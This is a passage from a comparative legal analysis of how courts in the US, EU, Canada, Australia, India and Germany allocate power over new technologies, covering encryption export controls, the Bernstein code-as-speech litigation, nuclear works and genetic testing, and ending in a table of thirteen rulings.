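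In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected CNN's claim that a California law requiring captions on its online videos would control its website nationwide, because CNN could add captions for Californian visitors alone. Four years later, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Supreme Court let states make online sellers collect sales tax even without a shop or warehouse in the state. The five-to-four decision overturned the Court's own rule from the era of mail-order catalogues.

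These rulings left *Pataki* with little support on its facts. Language in the Supreme Court's 1980s cases still supported its broadest idea, that a state may not control conduct elsewhere, until the Court read that language narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

### What remains after Ross

In 2018 California's voters banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the cost of new pens would fall on farmers in other states. The producers admitted that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that its practical effect was to control farming outside California, and that laws with such an effect are always or nearly always invalid.

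All nine justices rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases concerned states protecting their own consumers or businesses at the expense of others. Like Goldsmith and Sykes, he noted that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere, and that a ban on such effects would threaten them all.

The justices split over *Pike* balancing, and California won by five votes to four. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought that judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan accepted that courts could balance in some cases, but thought the producers had not described a substantial enough burden. The other four would have let the producers try to prove their case. Six justices therefore preserved the test, but a challenger who shows a substantial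 burden must still show that it clearly outweighs the law's benefit.

*Ross* leaves some of the older rule in place. Gorsuch treated state laws that directly regulate deals between outsiders with no connection to the state as a separate category. A federal appeals court relied on that distinction in 2025 to keep a Minnesota drug-price law on hold because the law reached sales made entirely in other states. A state internet law that applies only to services offered to the state's own residents would not fall into this category, even if a company finds it cheaper to change its service for everyone.

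Challengers have a better argument in the cases on trains and trucks, which Gorsuch also set apart. In those cases the Court struck down even-handed state laws because they obstructed the routes that trade travels along. A state order telling a backbone network how to route data would resemble the Illinois mudguard rule. A rule about what a website shows users in one state looks more like the pork law, provided the site can tell where its users are. Courts have not settled which comparison fits a service that runs as a single system for the whole country, and the same uncertainty affects disputes over state AI laws.

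Challenges to laws like New York's now rely mainly on free speech. In 2023 Texas required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults, and the industry sued. In 2025, when more than twenty states had similar laws, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three. It decided the case under the First Amendment and did not rule on interstate commerce.

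## Cryptography

American programmers also relied on free speech when they challenged their government's rules on encryption in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and cryptography is the science behind it. The programmers did not argue that the power to regulate encryption belonged to the states rather than Congress. Officials had already classified encryption by putting it on a list of controlled exports, and they later moved it to another list.

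### From munition to dual-use good

IBM finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971. When the US government asked for a standard way to protect its unclassified data, IBM reportedly offered a version with a 56-bit key, after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so the shorter key cut that number by a factor of 2^72, or nearly five thousand billion billion. Grimmett (2001), in *Encryption Export Controls*, a legal history written for Congress, reports that critics suspected the NSA didn't want companies to sell a cipher abroad that it couldn't break.

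Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President draws up a Munitions List of military goods, which exporters need a State Department licence to sell abroad. The Act does not let courts review what goes on the list. It covered almost all encryption, as "Auxiliary Military Equipment". In the early 1990s the department took nine narrow kinds off the list, including the encryption in cash machines, and it generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. No statute limited what encryption Americans could use at home. But software companies said it was impractical to make separate domestic and export versions of a product, so the export rule probably weakened the encryption sold at home as well.

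On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of *dual-use* goods, which have both civil and military uses. This changed less than the new label suggests, because exporters still generally needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the order withheld the exemption that applied to other dual-use software freely available to the public. The White House also said it would return encryption to the Munitions List if the new controls proved inadequate.

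The move did not affect the division of powers. *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson, 2003) explains that Congress used that statute to delegate its express power over foreign commerce to the executive. The states have no competing power over exports.

Congress could have settled the classification itself. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls went to five House committees. The commerce and international relations committees kept much of it, while the armed services committee rewrote it to give the President sole authority over dual-use encryption exports and to bar courts from reviewing his decisions. No version became law. By then the administration was loosening the rules, and from January 2000 companies could export encryption of any key length to most private buyers, after a technical review, in all but seven countries.

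### Old words in an emergency law

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, noticed that the Munitions List covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can recover the input. He thought anyone could easily build an encryption program out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, to show how. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department answered that he needed a licence for the code, instructions in English and an academic paper describing the method. It withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he had sued.

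Bernstein's lawsuit was mainly about speech, but it also raised the question of how old words apply to new technology. The export statute had lapsed in August 1994, and the President was keeping its regulations in force under a 1977 emergency powers Act. That Act gave him no authority over any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic or other personal communication" that transfers nothing of value. Similar words in section 51(v) of Australia's Constitution grant a power, but here they limit one. The Act also exempted "informational materials" such as films, books and CD-ROMs, unless the export statute controlled them. Bernstein argued that encryption software fell within both exemptions.

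Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). She thought the words about personal communication were too narrow to cover software, which could also be worth billions of dollars. Bernstein also argued that the emergency Act referred to the export list as it stood on 30 April 1994, when Congress last amended the exemption and encryption was not yet on the Commerce Department's list. Patel replied that Congress would hardly have frozen a list meant to follow the changing needs of national security.

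That argument is easier to accept than its constitutional equivalent, because Congress had told officials to keep revising the export list, and nobody has that job for the lists of powers in a federal constitution.

### Code as speech

Bernstein won on free speech grounds. Patel held that his code was speech, and that both the State Department's licensing rules and the Commerce Department's replacements were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* on 6 May 1999.

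Judge Betty Fletcher based her reasoning on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs. She found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would plainly be a prior restraint. The government answered that code differs from an equation because it can operate a computer. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and the same argument would then let the government license speech. She also objected to the procedure. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as "national security and foreign policy interests", the 90-day time limit no longer applied once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

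The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought exporting code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use encryption to protect their messages and very few use it to express ideas. He is surely right about most users, but the government had tried to license Bernstein's own use.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which counted as exporting them. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code, but that he would need a licence for an electronic copy if the text contained controlled software. A trial judge in Washington had already upheld the same distinction in 1996, when the State Department let an engineer named Karn export a book of source code but not a diskette of it. The government explained that a computer can run what is on a disk. But a reader could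 also type in or scan the printed code, and officials reserved the right to restrict print that scanned easily.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and that courts should consider the code's practical function when weighing the government's reasons for controlling it. The court didn't do that weighing itself because the government had rewritten its rules since the hearing. It sent the case back for a trial judge to consider the new rules.

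Much the same happened to Bernstein. The appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the new rules came out in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In February the Commerce Department told him he could post his code. He kept suing, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case summary, attributes the dismissal to lack of standing, meaning he no longer had an injury to sue over. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, attributes it to lack of ripeness, meaning the dispute was still hypothetical, and adds that the government had backed away from its regulations at the last hearing.

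The courts never issued a final ruling on whether the government could license encryption code, because the government could change the rules faster than the courts could judge them.

Export controls of this kind continued after the dispute over encryption, and the Commerce Department applied them to AI models in 2026. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) repeats an objection that software companies made in the 1990s, that controls may achieve little when foreign suppliers offer the same thing.

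### A furnace for Libya

The European Union has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty, and the states keep all others. Where a treaty makes a power exclusive to the Union, the states may act on that subject only if the Union authorises them.

In the 1990s, the European Community already had exclusive power over trade with the outside world, under Article 113 of the treaty then in force, while each state was responsible for its own national security. Controls on exporting dual-use goods concern both. The European Court of Justice addressed this overlap in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), a case about the export of a furnace.

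Werner, a German company, built a repair shop with a foundry in Libya between 1979 and 1982, and later received an order for a vacuum smelting oven to go with it. In 1991 Germany began requiring a licence to sell such ovens to buyers in Libya, because it feared they would help Libya's missile programme, and it refused Werner a licence. Werner sued, and a Frankfurt court asked whether the trade power covered a measure whose main aim was foreign policy.

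On 17 October 1995 the judges held that a measure that prevents or restricts exports is a trade measure, and that a security motive does not take it outside Article 113. They reasoned that differences between national rules would distort trade inside the Union, and that a state could otherwise shrink the Union's power whenever it decided that its own security required it. A Canadian or Indian court would have given more weight to the purpose of the German rule, which had little to do with commerce. The European approach is cruder, but it prevents a government from bringing a measure within its own power through the reasons it gives for it.

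Germany nevertheless kept its licence requirement. The Union's 1969 export regulation let member states restrict exports on grounds of public security. The judges read this exception broadly, to cover external as well as internal security, and accepted that a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations could affect its security.

The European Court of Justice's *Leifer* (1995), decided the same day, arose from a criminal trial in Darmstadt of three men accused of sending equipment and chemicals to Iraq without licences. The judges gave the same answer about the trade power and added that, under the exception, a state could require an exporter to prove that goods were for civil use, or refuse a licence if the goods were objectively suitable for military use. The national court had to check that any penalty was proportionate.

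The result was an exclusive Union power under which national officials made most of the decisions. Governments had already arranged it that way. The preamble to the Union's first dual-use regulation, adopted in 1994 and published on EUR-Lex, the Union's law database, described the contents of the control lists as "strategic" and therefore a matter for the member states, which agreed the lists separately as foreign policy. That is hard to reconcile with *Werner*, since deciding which goods need a licence is central to export control. A new regulation in 2000 moved the lists into the trade rules. According to the text on the legal database Lexploria, national authorities still decided on each licence, though within the common trade policy.

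The Union's lists include cryptography, although neither case concerned it, and the 2000 regulation counted sending software abroad by fax, telephone or electronic media as an export. Member states continued to set their own rules on domestic use of encryption. France, for instance, restricted private use of strong encryption until the end of the 1990s.

### Police access in Australia, India and Canada

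Export controls restrict the cryptography that leaves a country. By the 2010s, governments were more worried about encrypted messages at home, which their police could intercept but not read.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets national agencies and state police require communications companies to help them get at such messages. A *technical assistance notice* requires help that the company can already give. A *technical capability notice*, which only the national Attorney-General can issue, requires the company to build a new means of helping. Neither may require a systemic weakness in the encryption. The Act amends the Telecommunications Act 1997, which rests chiefly on section 51(v), the communications power. The Act's list of companies shows where the drafters thought that power might end. Most entries concern carriers, online services and the equipment or software used with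 them. The last two cover makers of data-processing devices and of software for networked computers, and apply only to "constitutional corporations", the companies that Parliament can regulate under section 51(xx) since *Work Choices*. A phone network is a communication service on any reading of *Brislan*, but a program may not be one merely because it is on a connected computer.

India's Parliament does not usually state which entry a law rests on, but Entry 31, on communications, is the obvious source for its encryption rules. Section 84A of the Information Technology Act 2000, added by a 2008 amendment, lets the national government prescribe methods of encryption. In 2015 the government published a draft policy under this section that would have made users keep unencrypted copies of their messages for 90 days, but withdrew it within days. Section 69 allows orders to decrypt information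 on grounds that include both national security, which is a national subject, and public order, which is a state subject. The Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the national government set encryption standards and lets officials demand messages in "intelligible format". Arun (2025), in *Communications Under Siege*, describes the 2023 Act as an extension of the colonial telegraph law of 1885, with "telecommunications" in place of "telegraph", and notes that the two houses debated it for a total of two hours and fifteen minutes.

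Canada controls exports of encryption through the Export and Import Permits Act, under which the national cabinet keeps a list of restricted goods. The trade and commerce power in section 91(2) of the 1867 Act supports this law. The Privy Council had accepted in 1881 that the power covers trade across the national border. In 1998 the government announced that Canadians could use whatever encryption they liked within the country.

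### Why regional legislatures left it alone

Interception, the older practice that encryption frustrates, led to disputes over which level of government could regulate it. In 1978 the High Court of Australia held that the national Act on intercepting phone calls was a complete statement of the law, so a New South Wales Act on listening devices could not apply to them. In 2008, by contrast, India's Supreme Court upheld provisions that let Maharashtra's police intercept the communications of organised criminals. The Bombay High Court had struck them down as an intrusion on Entry 31, the national power over communications, but the Supreme Court held that their main purpose was to fight crime and that they affected communications only incidentally. By that reasoning an Indian state could probably require suspects to hand over their encryption keys, though a duty on messaging companies to redesign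 their service would be harder to defend.

Regional governments had little reason to challenge the national encryption laws. Unlike with gambling, they had no licensing scheme or revenue at stake. Their police also gained from the laws. Indian state governments can issue decryption orders under section 69, and Australian state police can issue assistance notices with the national police commissioner's approval. In Canada, criminal procedure is a national subject, so the provinces had no wiretap laws of their own to protect.

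Users and companies were the ones with reasons to object. They can also raise the division of powers, as Dulcie Williams and Henry Goya Henry did in Australia, but a company that sells one messaging app to a whole country gains little by proving that the states should regulate it instead of the national government. It could then face six regulators in Australia or twenty-eight in India. WhatsApp's pending challenge to an Indian rule that would make it identify the first sender of a message rests on privacy and free speech.

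American states came closest to making their own encryption law. In 2016 legislators in California and New York introduced bills that would in effect have banned the sale of strongly encrypted smartphones, but both failed. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that buyers could cross a state border for a phone and download an encrypted app anywhere. Members of Congress responded with a bill to forbid such state laws, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Congressmembers Lieu, Farenthold, DelBene, and Bishop Introduce ENCRYPT Act* (2016). A later version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *ENCRYPT Act of 2021* (2021). Congress has therefore not used its commerce power to keep the states out, and after *Ross* a state rule on phones sold within its borders would not fail merely because manufacturers had to change the phones they sell elsewhere.

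In 2024, Nevada asked a state court to stop Meta from encrypting minors' messages by default, relying on its statute against deceptive trade practices rather than an encryption law. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the court granted a preliminary injunction in July 2026, after finding it reasonably likely that Meta had misled people about the safety of encryption in its Messenger app. Quebec had used the same kind of power when it enforced its consumer contract rules against Telus.

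## Nuclear energy and human genetics

Governments could fit encryption under old powers over trade and communications, but Canada's 1867 list of powers includes nothing like a nuclear reactor or a human embryo in a laboratory dish. Parliament took control of reactors by declaring them national works, and it tried to govern reproductive medicine and genetic testing as criminal law. Germany amended its constitution instead, and India's drafters put atomic energy on the national list from the start.

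### Declaring a reactor national

Section 92(10) of Canada's 1867 Act, the source of national power over interprovincial lines, contains another exception in paragraph (c). It lets Parliament take jurisdiction over a work that lies wholly inside one province, without the province's consent, by declaring it to be "for the general Advantage of Canada". Brideau and colleagues count more than 472 uses of this *declaratory power*, mostly for local railways. The power is odd in a federation because it lets one level of government expand its own jurisdiction by declaration.

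Parliament made such a declaration for nuclear works in the Atomic Energy Control Act of 1946 and repeated it in the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, which replaced the 1946 Act in 2000. The present declaration covers any work or undertaking built to develop, produce or use nuclear energy, or to possess or use a nuclear substance. Neither Act lists particular plants, so a new reactor comes under Parliament's authority without a further vote.

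The constitutional power covers "Works", which are physical things. But a power station needs people to run it, and a declaration about a building doesn't obviously settle who makes the rules for its staff. That question reached the Supreme Court of Canada through a case involving Ontario Hydro, a province-owned electricity company. A staff association asked Ontario's labour board for the right to represent the company's professional employees, including those at its nuclear stations. Some employees who opposed the association argued that national labour law covered the nuclear staff.

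On 30 September 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, by four votes to three, that the Canada Labour Code applied to workers at Ontario Hydro's nuclear power stations. Parliament had used its declaratory power, which lets it take jurisdiction over a local work by declaring it to be for the general advantage of Canada. Justice Gérard La Forest reasoned that Parliament had taken jurisdiction over the stations as working businesses, and that whoever controls the operation of a work must be able to control its labour relations. Ontario pointed to a 1982 amendment, section 92A, which gave the provinces exclusive power over managing sites that generate electricity. La Forest answered that the amendment did not change the declaratory power. He conceded that the power was drastic, but thought politics, not the courts, would restrain Parliament from abusing it.

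Justice Frank Iacobucci, dissenting with Justices Sopinka and Cory, thought Parliament had declared the stations national because they were nuclear, not because they made electricity. He saw Parliament's interest as safety and security, and did not think wage bargaining was integral to either. Common sense supports the dissent, because much of the work at a nuclear station is also done at a coal-fired one. But staffing and strikes can affect the safety of a reactor, and a line between nuclear and ordinary employees inside one plant would have been hard to enforce.

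The national government made little use of the power it had won. The Government of Canada's *Ontario Hydro Nuclear Facilities Exclusion from Part I* (1998), a cabinet regulation, removed the stations from the industrial relations part of the national code. A companion regulation on workplace safety, the Government of Canada's *Ontario Hydro Nuclear Facilities Exclusion from Part II*, relies on Ontario's safety Act, except for a few sections. Ontario's rules therefore applied to the stations again, but only because the national cabinet allowed it.

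Labour boards still have to decide how far a declaration extends beyond the licensed operator. Goldblatt Partners' *Divisional Court upholds Board decision on federal / provincial jurisdiction* (2019) reports that a general contractor on a nuclear clean-up project stayed under provincial labour law, although the declaration covered the project. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario Labour Relations Board Clarifies Federal Jurisdiction Over Construction Work* (2026) reports the opposite result for a nuclear laboratory in Mississauga, where outside firms had demolished offices and built a radiation lab. The licence covered about 90 per cent of the building. The operator, Candu, had to escort the workers in and out, train them in radiation safety, and answer to the national regulator for their conduct. The board concluded that the construction was inseparable from Candu's nuclear business. It had earlier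 refused to treat the construction of a bank branch as part of banking, which is also a federal matter.

### The national concern test

Nobody in the Ontario Hydro case disputed that Parliament had power over atomic energy itself. La Forest gave a second basis for that power, holding that atomic energy was a matter of national concern under the opening words of section 91, the ground the Court had used for aircraft in *Johannesson*. An Ontario judge had said much the same about a uranium mine in 1956. By 1993 the Court also had a proper test for such claims, which it had set out in a case about wood waste.

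A logging company, Crown Zellerbach, scooped bark and other debris off the seabed beside its log dump in Beaver Cove, which lies within British Columbia, and dropped it in deeper water a short distance out. According to ECOLEX's summary, *R. v. Crown Zellerbach Canada Ltd* (1988), prosecutors charged the company under the national Ocean Dumping Control Act, which banned dumping any substance at sea without a permit. They had no evidence that the waste had spread beyond the cove or harmed marine life.

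The Supreme Court upheld the Act by four votes to three. Justice Gerald Le Dain wrote that a matter of national concern must have a "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that clearly sets it apart from provincial matters. Its effect on provincial power must also be compatible with the constitution's basic division of powers. To judge whether a matter is single and indivisible, a court should consider how one province's failure to deal with its own part of the problem would affect people elsewhere, which is known as the *provincial inability* test. Le Dain thought marine pollution qualified, partly because salt water differs from fresh water and nobody at sea can see where provincial waters end.

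La Forest dissented in that case, arguing that because nearly every human activity pollutes, a national power over pollution could displace provincial control of industry and land. He would have required some link between the dumping and harm outside the province. Le Dain's point that the boundary is invisible explains why Parliament might need to regulate both sides of it, but it is a weaker reason for prosecuting someone who moved bark within a bay.

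The Court revised the test in the Supreme Court of Canada's *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). The Act set a minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions, which applied in any province whose own pricing was too weak. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote for six of the nine judges. Canadian Lawyer's *Majority finds matter is of national concern* describes his analysis as having three steps:

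1. The national government must show that the matter concerns the whole country enough to be worth considering under the doctrine at all.
2. The matter must be single, distinctive and indivisible. It has to be specific, and different in kind from provincial matters. The evidence must also show provincial inability, which now means that the provinces could not constitutionally do the job alone or together, that one province's refusal to take part would defeat the scheme elsewhere, and that its failure to act would have grave consequences beyond its borders.
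3. The effect on provincial power must be acceptable when weighed against the harm to other interests if Parliament could not act.

*Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test*, by Bankes, Leach and Olszynski, treats this as a new version of the doctrine, which seems fair. Le Dain had treated provincial inability as one indication of national concern among others, and Wagner made it a requirement. Wagner also accepted that a province could keep regulating the same activity for its own purposes, whereas Justice Kellock in *Johannesson* had thought that the provinces had no power over a matter of national concern.

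The result depended heavily on how Wagner described the matter. He defined it as "minimum national standards" for the price of emissions, which is much narrower than greenhouse gases or the climate, and a narrower matter passes the third step more easily. Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe objected that Parliament could attach the phrase "minimum national standards" to almost any provincial subject. Wagner answered that few subjects would pass the inability test, and the record so far supports him. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Yes, the Federal Government Can Put a Price on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021) notes that courts have recognised few national concerns in Canada's history. Justice Suzanne Côté accepted the subject as a national concern but thought this Act was invalid as drafted because it left too much to the cabinet.

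Nuclear energy easily passes the first step, since it involves weapons, long-lived waste and treaties on inspection. It is also a more specific subject than pollution, because a regulator can list the reactors and radioactive substances, and few other industries use them. The provinces could agree on safety standards, but any of them could withdraw, and the effects of an accident at Pickering, on the shore of Lake Ontario, would not stop at the provincial border. An agreement among provinces also could not give foreign governments a single authority to hold responsible for Canadian uranium.

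The result at the third step depends on how the court describes the federal matter. A power over nuclear safety and security removes little provincial authority, but a power over nuclear electricity would remove Ontario's authority over a large share of its electricity supply, including its prices and the jobs of the people who produce it. In 1993, La Forest described the matter broadly, as atomic energy. A court that followed Wagner's practice would probably choose something closer to Iacobucci's safety interest, and would then have trouble justifying federal control over wage bargaining through national concern alone. The declaration would still support the 1993 result, because Parliament can make one even if the provinces are able to act themselves.

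### The criminal law route

Section 91(27) gives Parliament exclusive power over criminal law. A valid criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty, and a criminal law purpose, such as public peace, order, security, health or morality. The test comes from a 1949 reference about Parliament's ban on margarine. The ban carried a penalty, but by then its real purpose was to protect dairy farmers from competition. The Supreme Court held that this purpose was economic and that the ban on making and selling margarine within a province was invalid.

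The criminal law power is not limited to the crimes that existed in 1867, so Parliament can use it for any new technology dangerous enough to forbid. Unlike the national concern power, it does not require proof that the provinces are unable to deal with the matter themselves. The Court upheld national rules on toxic substances under the criminal law power in 1997, and a licensing and registration scheme for guns in 2000. Both statutes relied on administrators as well as prosecutors. Mitchell's *Not a General Regulatory Power* describes the criminal law power as growing into a general power to regulate until the Court took up assisted reproduction in 2010.

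### Reproductive medicine in 2010

A royal commission, set up in 1989 under the geneticist Patricia Baird, had studied techniques such as in vitro fertilisation and called for national legislation. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004. Sections 5 to 7 banned human cloning, the sale of eggs and sperm, and paid surrogacy, among other things. Quebec accepted those bans but challenged most of the sections that followed, including rules requiring clinics and researchers to get a licence from a new national agency to handle embryos or reproductive material.

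In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), four judges would have upheld all of the disputed sections and four would have struck them all down. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the first group, read the Act as a set of prohibitions with supporting administrative provisions. In her view, Parliament wanted to forbid practices that degrade human life or endanger donors and children, and it used licences to exempt harmless ones. The provinces remained free to promote beneficial uses of the technology.

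Justices Louis LeBel and Marie Deschamps, for the other group, said that criminal law must suppress a real evil and rest on reasonable grounds to expect harm. They found no such evil in the licensed activities. The commission had treated help for infertile people as a good thing, and Parliament wanted to make it available under uniform standards, which they did not consider a criminal purpose. Quebec also had its own rules on medical consent and clinic permits, and its Civil Code made surrogacy contracts void, while the national Act implicitly allowed some. They also noted that in 2001 the health minister had told a committee he was counting on agreements with the provinces to settle the constitutional "concerns".

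Justice Thomas Cromwell, the ninth judge, decided the case with a result that none of his colleagues had proposed. He thought the disputed sections, as a whole, allowed "minute regulation of every aspect of research and clinical practice", which belongs to the provinces through their powers over hospitals and over property and civil rights. Assessing the sections one at a time, he upheld the rules requiring a donor's consent, the ban on taking sperm or eggs from donors under 18 (with narrow exceptions), and the rule on reimbursing donors and surrogate mothers. He struck down the general licensing of clinics and research and most of the system for collecting patients' information.

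Cromwell upheld the reimbursement rule, although it also required a licence, because it relaxed the ban on paying donors and surrogates, which everybody agreed was valid. The clinic licences, in his view, governed the ordinary practice of a branch of medicine. McLachlin argued that they supported the bans in section 5 just as the reimbursement rule supported the ban on payment. Their underlying disagreement was about whether Parliament had mainly feared the technology or mainly wanted it done well, and the commission's report contains plenty of evidence for both views. Canada's AI bill, which lapsed in 2025, would have raised a similar difficulty, since it combined a few new crimes with detailed duties for lawful systems.

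Parliament voted to abolish the agency in 2012.

### Genetic tests in 2020

The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 was much simpler, with no agency or licences. It forbids anyone to make a person take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract or service. It also forbids refusing to deal with somebody who declines, and using a person's test results without written consent. Doctors and researchers are exempt. An offender risks a fine of up to $1 million or up to five years in prison.

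The bill began in the Senate, and the House of Commons passed it against the cabinet's advice. Quebec then asked its Court of Appeal to rule on the law, and the court found it invalid. At the Supreme Court of Canada, the federal government joined Quebec in arguing that Parliament had exceeded its powers, which left a coalition of patients' groups to defend the Act.

The coalition won the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020) by five votes to four, but the five judges in the majority disagreed about the Act's purpose. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, with Justices Abella and Martin, said it protected people's control over their genetic information and so prevented discrimination. She found a threat to autonomy, privacy, equality and public health, and held that Parliament did not have to prove any particular degree of harm if it had reason to expect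 some. Justices Michael Moldaver and Suzanne Côté said the Act protected health. Parliament had heard that people were refusing tests because an insurer or employer might use the results against them, and that some of them died of preventable diseases.

Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for the four dissenters, classified the Act as a regulation of contracts, particularly insurance and employment contracts, which are a provincial matter. He thought Parliament was promoting health without having identified a well-defined threat to it. The drafting gives his view some support, since the disputed sections cover test results but not family medical history, and they do not forbid an insurer to charge more based on results that a customer has agreed to share. *Constitutionalism and the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act Reference* (2020) also criticises the Act's form as a poor match for its aims,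 and describes the outcome as "three-to-two-to-four".

Five judges agreed that Parliament may use the criminal law against conduct that frightens people away from medical care. That holding is narrower than Karakatsanis's opinion suggests, and only three judges endorsed the lower threshold for harm.

The two Acts differ most in how much they left unregulated. The 2004 Act told clinics how to carry on a lawful activity, and its rules would have governed their daily work. The 2017 Act forbids certain conduct but does not otherwise tell insurers or laboratories how to run their businesses. Justice Rosalie Abella, the only judge to sit on both cases, voted to strike down the licensing rules and to uphold the ban on forced testing. Her votes fit that distinction, but the court split four, four and one in the first case and five to four in the second, so the distinction does not offer a legislature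 much certainty.

### Writing the technology in

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, did not mention nuclear energy, and the Allies at first restricted German work on it. When the government wanted a national nuclear law, it tried to amend the Basic Law, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The first attempt failed in the Bundestag in July 1957, during an angry debate about nuclear weapons. Bavaria and other *Länder* passed temporary laws, and a research reactor near Munich started up that autumn. The amendment succeeded in December 1959. It gave the national parliament a concurrent power to legislate on the peaceful production and use of nuclear energy, building and running plants, protection against radiation, and the disposal of radioactive material. Parliament passed its Atomic Energy Act at the same time.

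The new entry covers the whole industry in plain words, which settled the classification question that took Canada decades. A companion article allowed the *Länder* to issue licences on the national government's behalf and under its instructions. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, North Rhine-Westphalia held up the licence for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the *Land* had to follow the national minister's instructions even if it thought them wrong, but the reactor never opened.

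In 1990 Germany's parliament, like Canada's, had no power over reproductive medicine as such, so it passed the Embryo Protection Act as a criminal statute, with prison terms for cloning and for creating embryos for research. A 1994 constitutional amendment added artificial insemination in humans, the analysis and artificial modification of genetic information, and organ transplants to the concurrent list. In 2009 parliament used the new entry, along with older ones for insurance and labour law, to pass a detailed law on genetic testing that covers doctors' duties, laboratory quality, employers and insurers. Canada's Parliament has no comparable entry, which is why the 2017 Act had to be a criminal law and could not go further than it did.

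After the Privy Council rejected Canada's national unemployment insurance scheme in 1937, the provinces agreed to add the subject to Parliament's list of powers, and the amendment passed in 1940. Since 1982 such a change has needed the consent of seven provinces with at least half the population, and nobody has added a subject to the national list in that way. Amendment has also been difficult in Australia, where a vote on aviation failed in 1937. Amending a constitution works best where legislators can do it without a referendum and regional governments have a say in the vote and help carry out the law, as in Germany.

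India's drafters had an advantage over those in all of these countries because they wrote their lists after Hiroshima. Entry 6 of the national list is "Atomic energy and mineral resources necessary for its production". But the states control the police and have power over land. In September 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan and protests by villagers, Tamil Nadu's cabinet asked the national government to halt work on a nearly finished plant at Kudankulam. Protesters kept most workers out for months. Work resumed fully in March 2012, after the state government reversed its position and sent in the police.

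## What the cases have in common and where they differ

National legislatures won nine of the thirteen rulings below. Seven of those wins are Canadian, so the total is better evidence about Canada than about federations in general.

| Ruling | Technology | Words in issue | Target of the disputed law | Ground of decision | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* (US, 1878) | Telegraph | Powers over commerce and post roads | Rivals of a local monopoly | Congress's Act overrode Florida's grant | National |
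| *Toronto v Bell* (Canada, 1905) | Telephone | "Telegraphs", "other Works and Undertakings" | Poles and trenches in city streets | Local and long-distance service form one undertaking | National |
| Aircraft reference (Canada, 1931) | Aircraft | Section 132, on Empire treaties | All flying and aerodromes | Mainly the Paris convention | National |
| Radio reference (Canada, 1932) | Radio | "Telegraphs", "other Works and Undertakings" | Transmitters and receivers | One undertaking, plus a treaty ground that later judges dropped | National |
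| *Brislan* (Australia, 1935) | Radio | "telephonic, and other like services" | Unlicensed receivers | Broadcasting is telephonic, or like it | National |
| *Burgess* (Australia, 1936) | Aircraft | Powers over interstate trade and "external affairs" | Every flight, including local ones | No general power, and the rules strayed from the treaty | Regional |
| *First Television Case* (Germany, 1961) | Television | *Post- und Fernmeldewesen* | A national television company | The power covers signals, not programmes | Regional, except for signals |
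| *Dionne* (Canada, 1977) | Cable television | Interprovincial undertakings | Local cable systems | Cable is a link in the broadcasting chain | National |
| *Ontario Hydro* (Canada, 1993) | Nuclear power | "Works" declared national | Labour relations at the plants | The declaration covers running the plant | National |
| Assisted reproduction reference (Canada, 2010) | Fertility medicine | Criminal law | Clinics and researchers | Most of the disputed rules regulated medicine | Mostly regional |
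| Genetic testing reference (Canada, 2020) | Genetic tests | Criminal law | Forced testing and disclosure | A valid criminal purpose | National |
| Quebec site-blocking case (Canada, 2021) | Internet | Power over telecommunications | Internet providers | The law regulated carriers as carriers | National |
| *Junglee Games* (India, 2026) | Online games | "Betting and gambling" | Companies and players staking money | Staking money on any game is betting | Regional |

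### Networks and what people do on them

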